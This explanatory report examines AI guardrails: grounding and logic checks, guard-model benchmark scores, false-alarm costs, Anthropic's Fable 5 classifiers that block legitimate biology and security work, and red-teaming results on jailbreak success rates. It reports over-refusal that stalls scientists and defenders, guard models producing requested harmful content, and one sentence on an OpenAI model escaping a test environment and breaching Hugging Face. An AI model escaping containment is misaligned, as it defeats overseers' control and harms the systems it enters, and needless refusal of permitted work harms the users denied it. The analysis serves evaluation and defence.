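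A single score for the whole answer can hide such a mistake. If the score is the share of claims that the documents support, an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9. It would pass a threshold of 0.85, even though the employee may act on the unsupported claim.

The grounding check also only measures whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved documents, so its score can mislead when they are outdated or incomplete. If the company changed its leave policy last month and the search returned the old handbook, an outdated answer gets a high score. A correct answer gets a low score if the search missed the page that supports it.

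### Translating an answer into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks are for rules in which several conditions interact, such as those for insurance, benefits or loans. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer first uploads a document, and a language model extracts variables and formal rules from it. The customer then reviews the rules and tests them on sample questions. After that, a language model translates each question and answer into the same variables, and a logic program tests whether the answer agrees with the rules. *VERAFI* (2025), a study of AI for finance, traces the product to a method developed mostly at AWS and described in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025).

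AWS demonstrates the product with a mortgage policy. Here is an invented rule of that kind:

approved ⇔ (down payment ≥ 20%) and (credit score ≥ 650)

Call the rules R, the facts the customer gave F, and the chatbot's claim C. The program asks whether R, F and C can all be true together, and whether R, F and the opposite of C can. Say the chatbot tells each of these customers that they qualify:

| What the customer said | Can the claim be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Finding |
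|---|---|---|---|
| 25% down payment, score of 700 | Yes | No | Valid |
| 25% down payment, score of 620 | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 25% down payment, no score given | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| 25% down payment, a score of 620 and also of 700 | No | No | Impossible |

The third row shows the main advantage over a grounding check. The chatbot's "yes" might be right, but it depends on a credit score that nobody has mentioned. The finding makes that explicit, so the chatbot can ask for the score.

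The logic is exact, but it relies on a language model's translation of the text, which can be wrong. If the model turns "I've saved about a fifth of the price" into the wrong number, the system produces a rigorous proof about the wrong facts. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that the system returns "translation ambiguous" instead of a verdict when confidence in the translation falls below a threshold the customer sets. The system also can't check facts that have no variable. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the system may return "valid" if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

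The checks also handle only US English and need the complete answer, so they can't run while the main model is still writing. They only report what they find, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask a question.

### What the advertised figures measure

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) never defines the figure in its title. "Up to" suggests a best case, and the number could change a great deal depending on how AWS counts undecided answers. If the system returned a definite verdict on 600 of 1,000 answers and got 594 right, its accuracy would be 99% counting only definite verdicts and 59% counting every answer. A bank may want a careful system that often declines to decide, but the bank would still have to handle the other 400 answers.

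Makers of guard models more often report an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts the guard catches with the share of its flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful texts the guard catches, FP the number of harmless texts it flags and FN the number of harmful texts it misses. F1 depends heavily on how much of the test set is harmful. The guardrail in the table of 1,000 requests near the start caught 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. With 20 harmful requests in the thousand, its F1 is 32/85, or 0.38. With the same error rates on a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, its F1 would be 800/925, or 0.86. Public test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful text than ordinary traffic does, so scores on them are a poor guide to how many of a guard's flags will be right in use.

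OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 82.9% for both sizes of the model on a moderation set that OpenAI published in 2022. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot, the smaller model scored 79.9% and the larger 79.3%, so the larger model costs more to run but scored no higher on either set. OpenAI also used a stricter internal test that applied several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model got every policy right. Scores on that test aren't comparable with the F1 scores, because a model that was right 95% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would score 77%.

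A guard can also lose points for following its own policy. If a test set labels insults as harmful and the guard's policy allows them, every insult counts as a miss. This may explain some of the differences in *Exstill* (2026), which tested six guard models on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. Gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless content, compared with 9.8% for the researchers' own guard model. Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points lower than that model in English. The test was large and gave every model the same items, but the researchers had an interest in their own product doing well.

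### Ten guard models on 1,445 prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, had no guard model of his own to promote. Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, ran ten published guard models on 1,445 English prompts and counted how often each gave the expected verdict. About 1,300 prompts came from public collections. Young's study added 145 new ones, many of them phrased as professional requests from business or research. Nine of the models did as follows:

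| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
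| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The tenth, a community version of Llama Guard, caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts.

All nine guards did worse on the new prompts, but part of the drop comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Around 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. (The paper's counts don't quite agree, since its sources add up to 1,545 prompts.) A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much higher on the public group than on the new one, even if it treats all prompts the same way. If each guard handled harmless prompts equally well in both groups, Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of harmful public prompts and 19% of harmful new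 ones, so almost all of its 26-point drop came from the mix. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's detection of harmful prompts really did collapse, from 91% to 30%.

Young suspects that some guard models were trained on the public prompts or close variants of them, but concedes that the study can't prove it. The new prompts may also have been harder, since a request worded like a corporate security review doesn't show whether the person asking works in corporate security. Testing new prompts as blunt as the old ones would have helped to separate the two explanations. The estimates are also rough, to within about eight percentage points, because there were only 145 new prompts. Still, either explanation is a problem for a buyer who chose Qwen3Guard for its benchmark scores.

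Young recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 5B where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy dropped least. The recommendation is weak because this guard caught about half the harmful prompts in either group and failed to pass a third of the harmless ones. The evidence that smaller guards beat larger ones in the same family is also weak. ShieldGemma's smaller version scored about 8 points higher than the larger, but when Young changed only the template around the prompt, the smaller version's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by one point.

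Two guard models sometimes answered the request instead of judging it. Nemotron Safety 8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%, and some of those answers contained the harmful material requested. A program found these cases by looking for long, conversational outputs, and Young checked a sample by hand. The models probably did this because both began as general language models trained to be helpful, and fine-tuning didn't fully replace that behavior.

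Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guard produces new harmful content. In most products, however, only software receives the guard's output, so users would never read it. The more common danger is that the software finds no verdict and must still block or allow the prompt. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and clearly allowed 12.5%. The remainder, more than a third, presumably had no readable verdict. A system that blocks prompts when the verdict is missing would stop all of these, while one that allows them would miss about half of all harmful prompts.

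### Jev on old public prompts

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured how adding a guard changes a complete system. They put Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and sent the combined system 970 public prompts. Of these, 720 were labeled harmful and 250 were safe but sounded dangerous, such as a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo. Jev blocked every prompt it scored as at least 50% likely to be harmful.

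The small model answered 527 of the 720 harmful prompts (73.2%) without Jev and 17 (2.4%) with it. Jev also blocked 24 of the 250 safe prompts (9.6%), including "What is suicide?". The main model refused three other safe prompts with or without Jev.

"Answered" here means only that the reply was not empty and contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases. One of the researchers read 40 of the 527 answers and found 34 harmful, so the number of harmful answers without Jev was probably nearer 450. The benefit also depends on the main model. A guard can stop many harmful answers from a weak model that answers almost three in four harmful requests, but fewer from a leading model, which would refuse most of these prompts unaided.

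The harmful prompts came from two collections, AdvBench (2023) and XSTest (2024). With Jev in place, the system answered 0.4% of those from AdvBench and 7.5% of those from XSTest. AdvBench consists of blunt requests, and Jev gave them an average harm probability of 98%. Old public sets like these can show whether a guard is connected properly and recognizes plainly harmful requests, and XSTest can also show whether it overreacts to alarming words. Neither set can show how a guard handles new kinds of requests or people who adapt to it, and neither resembles ordinary traffic, in which few messages mention violence. The prompts have been public for years, so a developer may have trained a guard on them, and TypeSafe has published too little about Jev to rule that out.

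The researchers also tried having Jev check the reply when its verdict on the prompt was uncertain. This second check blocked 7 harmful replies and 6 harmless ones. Jev received the reply without the question, the same limitation that led Anthropic to replace its separate output classifier with an exchange classifier.

Jev did worse on other data. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that it flagged 27% of harmless requests, more than any other model tested, and caught 62% of phishing emails. Judges built on GLM, a family of Chinese language models, caught 77% to 81%. Detecting phishing requires an overall judgment about an email, and Jev seems to do better when there is a clear rule to check. According to *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026), TypeSafe's own launch tests measured how often Jev agreed with two leading language models, not how often it was right.

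### Speed and price

A small classifier adds little to the total response time. In a student project by Abdulkadir (2025), *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, a filter took about 0.1 seconds to check answers that had taken 7 to 9 seconds to write. But it checked finished answers, so users of a chatbot that normally shows each word as it is written would wait 7 to 9 seconds before seeing anything.

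Botmonster Tech puts Jev's response time at roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds and its price at $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, checking a million messages of 500 tokens each costs $21. Long conversations cost more to check. A million inputs of 19,300 tokens each, the average in Anthropic's Claude.ai sample, would cost about $810.

Models that read a policy have to process it again with every text, unless the software can cache it. With a 1,500-token policy and a 60-token forum post, 96% of the input is policy, and the model then writes out its reasoning. Shieldstral can add to this work, since a test on Bluesky's rules made ten separate calls for each post, one for each kind of harm. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. It uses a cascade to limit this computation, and sometimes lets the slower check finish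 after the user has seen the answer. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks slow down as a policy gains variables, and AWS charges for every check, even one that ends without a verdict.

*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) describes Red Hat's comparison of Jev with its own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat sells those guardrails as part of its AI platform, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Any cost comparison also depends on volume, because Jev charges by the token, while the computer needed to run a downloaded guard model costs the same whether it is busy or idle. If that computer costs $1,500 a month, the downloaded model is cheaper than Jev only above about 71 million 500-token messages a month. Few companies have that much traffic, but some will still run their own guard because using Jev means sending customers'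 messages to another company.

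## Where to set the threshold, and who bears the false alarms

Lowering a guardrail's threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends a great deal on how rare harmful requests are, and requests for real help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack are probably very rare.

### When almost every request is harmless

Take 10 million exchanges with a chatbot, 100 of them harmful. The 100 is an invented number, and the true one is hard to find out because nobody can count the harmful requests that every check missed. Suppose a guardrail catches 95 of the 100. The table shows what happens at two false-positive rates, which match the refusal rates Anthropic published for its 2026 and 2025 classifiers:

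| | At 0.05% | At 0.38% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 5,000 | about 38,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.9% | 0.25% |

Even at the lower rate, about 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. (Anthropic's figures also include justified refusals, but with so few harmful exchanges the difference is negligible.)

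The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r is the share of harmful ones that the guardrail catches and f is the false-positive rate. When π is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on f than on r. If the guardrail caught all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95, that share would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0% at the 0.05% false-positive rate. For half the flags to be correct, the guardrail could flag only 95 harmless exchanges in 10 million, about a fiftieth of the 5,000 in the table. The result also depends on the invented number of harmful exchanges. With 1,000 instead of 100, 16% of flags would be correct, and with 10, about 0.2%.

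A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 54. That justifies looking more closely or having a weaker model answer, but it is weak grounds for a ban. If each flag came from a different account and the developer suspended them all, it would suspend about 5,000 innocent users to stop 95 guilty ones. People could check the flags instead, but at five minutes each, 5,095 flags would take about 425 hours.

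Some users set off more false alarms than others. A virologist's ordinary work may trigger the guardrail every day, while someone who uses the same chatbot to write wedding speeches may never trigger it. Waiting for a second flag on the same account therefore screens out fewer false alarms than it would if they fell on users at random.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through.

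The margin catches some harmful requests that the classifier scores too low. It also makes jailbreaks less useful. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior, so a person who gets slightly past the classifier may only get help with requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to be dangerous anyway.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company expected the extra blocking to frustrate users but accepted this to make the model's other abilities widely available. After a government order led it to withdraw Fable 5 that month, Anthropic added another classifier, which flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

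In a post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
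| Benign use | Debugging, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

The low-risk category largely coincides with the safety margin, although some benign requests fall into the margin too.

These categories affect what counts as a false positive. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. If the classifier blocks a tester's request, it has denied help to a legitimate user, but it has worked as Anthropic intended. A false-positive rate that counts only departures from the policy would leave out this block. Anyone comparing such rates between developers, or between versions of one model, therefore needs to know which legitimate work each policy blocks on purpose.

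### Fewer than 5% of sessions

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered the flagged requests.

A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above. If every session had 20 exchanges, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, then fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean fallbacks in about 0.26% of exchanges. Real fallbacks cluster, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

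The clustering also means that users can have very different experiences even when the average is the same. Suppose biologists account for 3% of sessions and hit a fallback in 95% of them, while everyone else hits one in 1%. The average is 3.8%, which is under 5%, yet the model offers biologists little beyond access to Opus. These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from Anthropic's policy. At launch, Anthropic had Fable fall back on most biology and chemistry requests because it wanted to release the model soon and had not yet worked out which of those requests were safe.

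Outside evaluators found large differences between fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another benchmarking firm, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Test sets contain far more graduate-level science than ordinary traffic, so these rates don't contradict the 5% and are closer to what a working scientist would have encountered.

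The fallbacks also made the tests hard to interpret. Through the developer interface, a flagged question returned a refusal, and the evaluator could either retry it on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Vals AI scored Fable both ways. The choice barely changed Fable's score on the overall Vals AI index, which was 75.14% with Opus's answers and 74.92% without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, excluding Opus's answers lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Opus had supplied about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score.

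In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch happened automatically, sometimes partway through a task. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had done the work. On the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that Fable completed alone, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the tasks that Opus took over were included, the gap widened from 1 to 2 percentage points (22.0% against 24.0%).

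Both ways of scoring are valid. A buyer wants to know what the product will do, including its fallbacks, while a researcher tracking AI progress wants to know what the model can do. But Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score that includes fallbacks may soon be out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

### Scientists who met the filter

Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates how active genes are from RNA sequencing data. On the day Fable 5 came out, Patro wrote and submitted a detailed plan for translating salmon from C++ into Rust. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* that the system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8.

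The request was for programming, but it presumably looked like biology because of the program's purpose. The false alarm caused only modest disruption. Patro had already used earlier Opus models for similar translations, which went fairly smoothly, and later finished this one too. Opus would not have helped with a harder task that only Fable could do.

Some false alarms seem to have had even less to do with the request. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a report from Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, that Fable fell back to another model in Claude Code, and adds that users said this could happen on their first message. Because the classifiers also check files and stored memory, a disease modeler's project folder could plausibly set off the biology filter before the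 user asks anything, in which case rephrasing the request wouldn't help.

These are individual complaints, and people whose requests went through had no reason to write about them, so the complaints can show what kinds of mistake happen but not how often. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* also mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task. This can be more disruptive than a refusal at the start, because the user may have to check or redo half-finished work.

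### The August biology update

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, the team rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

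In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The drop mainly helped people with everyday questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

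A developer can cut false alarms by raising the threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through. Or it can make the classifier better at separating harmful from harmless requests, which can cut false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. Rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier is the second kind of change, and Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. But its diagram also shows the boundary moving through the old safety margin, which leaves less protection when the classifier scores a request wrongly.

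Anthropic did not give the classifier's miss rate before and after the update, which would help show how much protection was lost, if any. It wrote only that it had checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier rerouted 100,000 biology requests, 20 of them harmful, and the new one reroutes 15,000, including all 20. If the new one missed 10 of those harmful requests, the 85% drop would change by only about 0.01 percentage points.

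It is also unclear which requests the 85% drop covers. In August the figure applied to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is correct, a toxicology researcher could have seen no improvement.

### Defenders and the "safety penalty"

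Security staff object to guardrails because defending a system often requires the same knowledge as attacking it. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, argues that a guardrail may refuse to untangle malicious code or explain how an attack works, leaving the analyst to do the job by hand. During a live attack, the delay helps the intruder, who can run a downloadable model with few restrictions and lose no time to refusals.

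Bianco's main example dates from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, but it refused, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response and that most organizations couldn't have made it so quickly.

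The refusal caused a delay, but Bianco doesn't say how long it lasted or whether a guardrail or the model's own training produced the refusal. If training produced it, loosening a classifier wouldn't help. Anthropic lists incident response and reverse engineering of malware as benign, so if Fable's classifiers blocked such work, that would be a mistake even under Anthropic's own rules.

The argument that attackers face no penalty depends on how good the unrestricted models are. Bianco believes these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If they had closed all of it, restricting Fable would burden defenders and protect nobody. If a gap remains, attackers are at some disadvantage because they have to use a weaker model. A defender whose request falls back to Opus also gets a capable model but not the best one, and an outright refusal is worse. In either case, security teams would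 do well to follow Bianco's advice to measure how often their models refuse and have another model ready before they need it.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rules. Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have and attackers often don't. It still isn't allowed to search compiled programs for flaws or write exploits. Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cyber safeguards. Part of that expected drop comes from permitting work that the old policy blocked, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

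Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 provides better evidence about accuracy. To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. They blocked more than Opus 5's because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model. The new classifiers also caught essentially every example in Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests.

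That is more than Anthropic published about the biology update, but a classifier that misses none of 300 examples could still miss up to 1% of similar requests. The examples also came from the company that built the classifier, so they probably resemble its training data.

### Dialects, languages and groups

False alarms can also depend on how a person writes. The clearest evidence comes from older classifiers for offensive posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on widely used collections of labeled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. The bias began with the human labels. People were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

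Words for social groups can cause similar errors. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that a classifier gave harmless comments high toxicity scores if they contained words such as "gay", which had appeared unusually often in toxic training examples. Adding harmless training examples with the same words reduced these errors.

Both studies predate modern guard models and concern insults rather than weapons, so their numbers may not carry over, but the cause could. A guardrail learns what harmless text looks like from its training data, and if few of the harmless examples are in a certain dialect, the dialect alone may raise the score. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026), a study of AI for settings such as schools and therapy, argues that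 fixed categories and limited labeled data leave gaps in what filters such as Llama Guard cover, especially for languages other than English and for implicit bias.

An overall false-positive rate is a poor way to find such problems. If a tenth of users write in a dialect with twice the usual rate of false alarms, the overall rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.055%. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives a single refusal rate, 0.34% on Claude.ai, for harmless but sensitive requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The test also left out the production classifiers, so it measures only the model's own refusals. To find uneven false alarms, a developer would have to run the same harmless requests through the whole system in several dialects and report the rate for each dialect separately.

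### If one miss could be catastrophic

Anthropic's reply to complaints about biology is that a false alarm is annoying, while a miss could be catastrophic. A simple rule makes the argument precise. Blocking a request is worthwhile if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the request is harmful, M is the average cost of letting a harmful one through and F is the cost of blocking a harmless one. Suppose M is $10 million. In the earlier example, a flagged exchange had a 1 in 54 chance of being harmful, so it would be worth blocking unless a false alarm cost more than about $190,000. An unflagged exchange has about a 1 in 2 million chance of being harmful, so it should go through if a false alarm costs $50. If a false alarm costs only $1, even unflagged exchanges should go to the weaker model, which amounts to closing the whole field. Anthropic did something close to this with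 biology in June.

So the argument can justify very broad blocking if the numbers are right. M is the hardest to estimate. Most harmful answers lead to no attack, so M is the chance that an answer leads to one, times the damage. It counts only the extra help the answer gives, since the person could still ask Opus or search elsewhere.

Anthropic supports a high M with its own tests, in which Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. It also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain chemical or biological weapons programs. In the later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed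 to develop a new one.

F can also be large, because the harmless requests include work on vaccines and drugs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the unrestricted version had sped up parts of drug design by about ten times for its own protein designers, which suggests how much might be lost by blocking such requests. A developer may underestimate F because a delayed treatment is harder to trace to a guardrail than an attack is to a missed request. Harmless and dangerous work also often look alike in biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

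The argument therefore supports broad blocking of virology requests, where M may be enormous, but gives little support for sending a question about cholesterol results to a weaker model, except as a temporary measure while the developer builds a classifier that can tell such questions from virology requests.

### Letting trusted users through

Trusted access gives the developer information that the text of a request often lacks. If a developer has checked that a user works in a vaccine laboratory, p is much lower for that user's questions about viruses, so a higher threshold makes sense.

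Anthropic runs two such schemes. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers a version of the model with looser biology safeguards and leaves the other safeguards in place. Its Cyber Verification Program does the same for defensive security work. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers factors including their biosafety and security controls before it grants access. It admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

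For many users, the first burden is waiting. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it expected some biomedical researchers to gain access to the model's biology capabilities within weeks. By September 1, it had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences program, in partnership with the US government, but had not yet opened enrollment to scientists generally. At that point, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both life scientists and security teams can now apply for the latest model.

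Applicants also have to prove who they are and what they do, which is easiest for large institutions with compliance staff. OpenAI's scheme leaves out anyone whose institution has no agreement with the company, such as an independent researcher or a student at a small college. Such programs can therefore reduce the total number of false alarms while shifting a larger share of them onto people with fewer resources. Vetting also doesn't remove the risk, because an insider or someone who steals a vetted user's login faces the looser guardrails too.

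Ordinary users also lost some privacy. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. It explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests, and that stored exchanges help it find false positives. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and to delete nearly all of it after 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles that it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because they would have left the puzzles on Anthropic's servers.

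Anthropic has since developed an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Business customers store the data on cloud systems they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. As of September, Anthropic planned to introduce it in stages starting in the fall, and was letting eligible customers use Fable with no data retention in the meantime.

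## What testing shows about misuse risk

False alarms are justified only if guardrails prevent harm. Developers can't test this directly, because they would have to give real attackers a model both with and without its guardrails. Developers and outside researchers rely on red-teaming instead. In those tests, the best guardrails have become much harder to bypass. Estimating how much harm this prevents requires several more numbers, most of which come from experiments or expert judgment.

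### Ten questions and a prototype

Anthropic ran its first big test through HackerOne, a company that organizes programs in which outsiders are paid to find flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the system answered.

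A separate language model scored each answer against a checklist of the information a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unrestricted model's answer. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports.

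Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours comes from the low end of an estimate. The team estimated the time from usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

The scoring could have made attacks look either more or less successful than they were. The checklist rewarded long answers, so Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring ones were much less useful than an unrestricted model's. But participants got paid once they reached half the detail, which gave them little reason to keep improving an attack. The bigger problem is that the test used the early prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. It showed that a very strict classifier can hold off determined people for thousands of hours, but it didn't show that a usable one can.

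Anthropic also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system:

| System | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---:|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Model with trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and an input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of the protection came from the classifiers, which cut successful attacks by a factor of about 28. But 84% of the prompts failed even against the model with no safety training, probably because participants had altered the questions so much that the answers no longer counted. The 99.5% of attacks that failed include these prompts, so that figure alone overstates how much the guardrails helped.

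### 95% against 14%

Anthropic tested the usable version with automated attacks. It collected 5,681 prompts aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions, built from attack methods it had left out of the classifiers' training data. The system blocked over 95% of the prompts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The team had already removed prompts that didn't work on an unrestricted model, so ineffective prompts don't inflate these figures.

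This is good evidence that the classifiers generalize beyond the attacks they were trained on, but weaker evidence that they would stop a person who keeps trying, because the prompts were fixed in advance and not revised when they failed. Anthropic also set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, which may slightly inflate the result.

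People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the 95% figure comes from automated attacks on a different system, the usable version.

### One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues later had people attack the four more practical systems compared earlier. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. The intervals in the last column were calculated for this report from their counts.

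| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

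The attempts number in the hundreds of thousands, but the precision depends on the vulnerabilities, and there are very few of those. A Poisson interval, the usual choice for counts of rare events, covers the rates that could plausibly have produced the count. With one event, the limits on the expected number λ come from two equations:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

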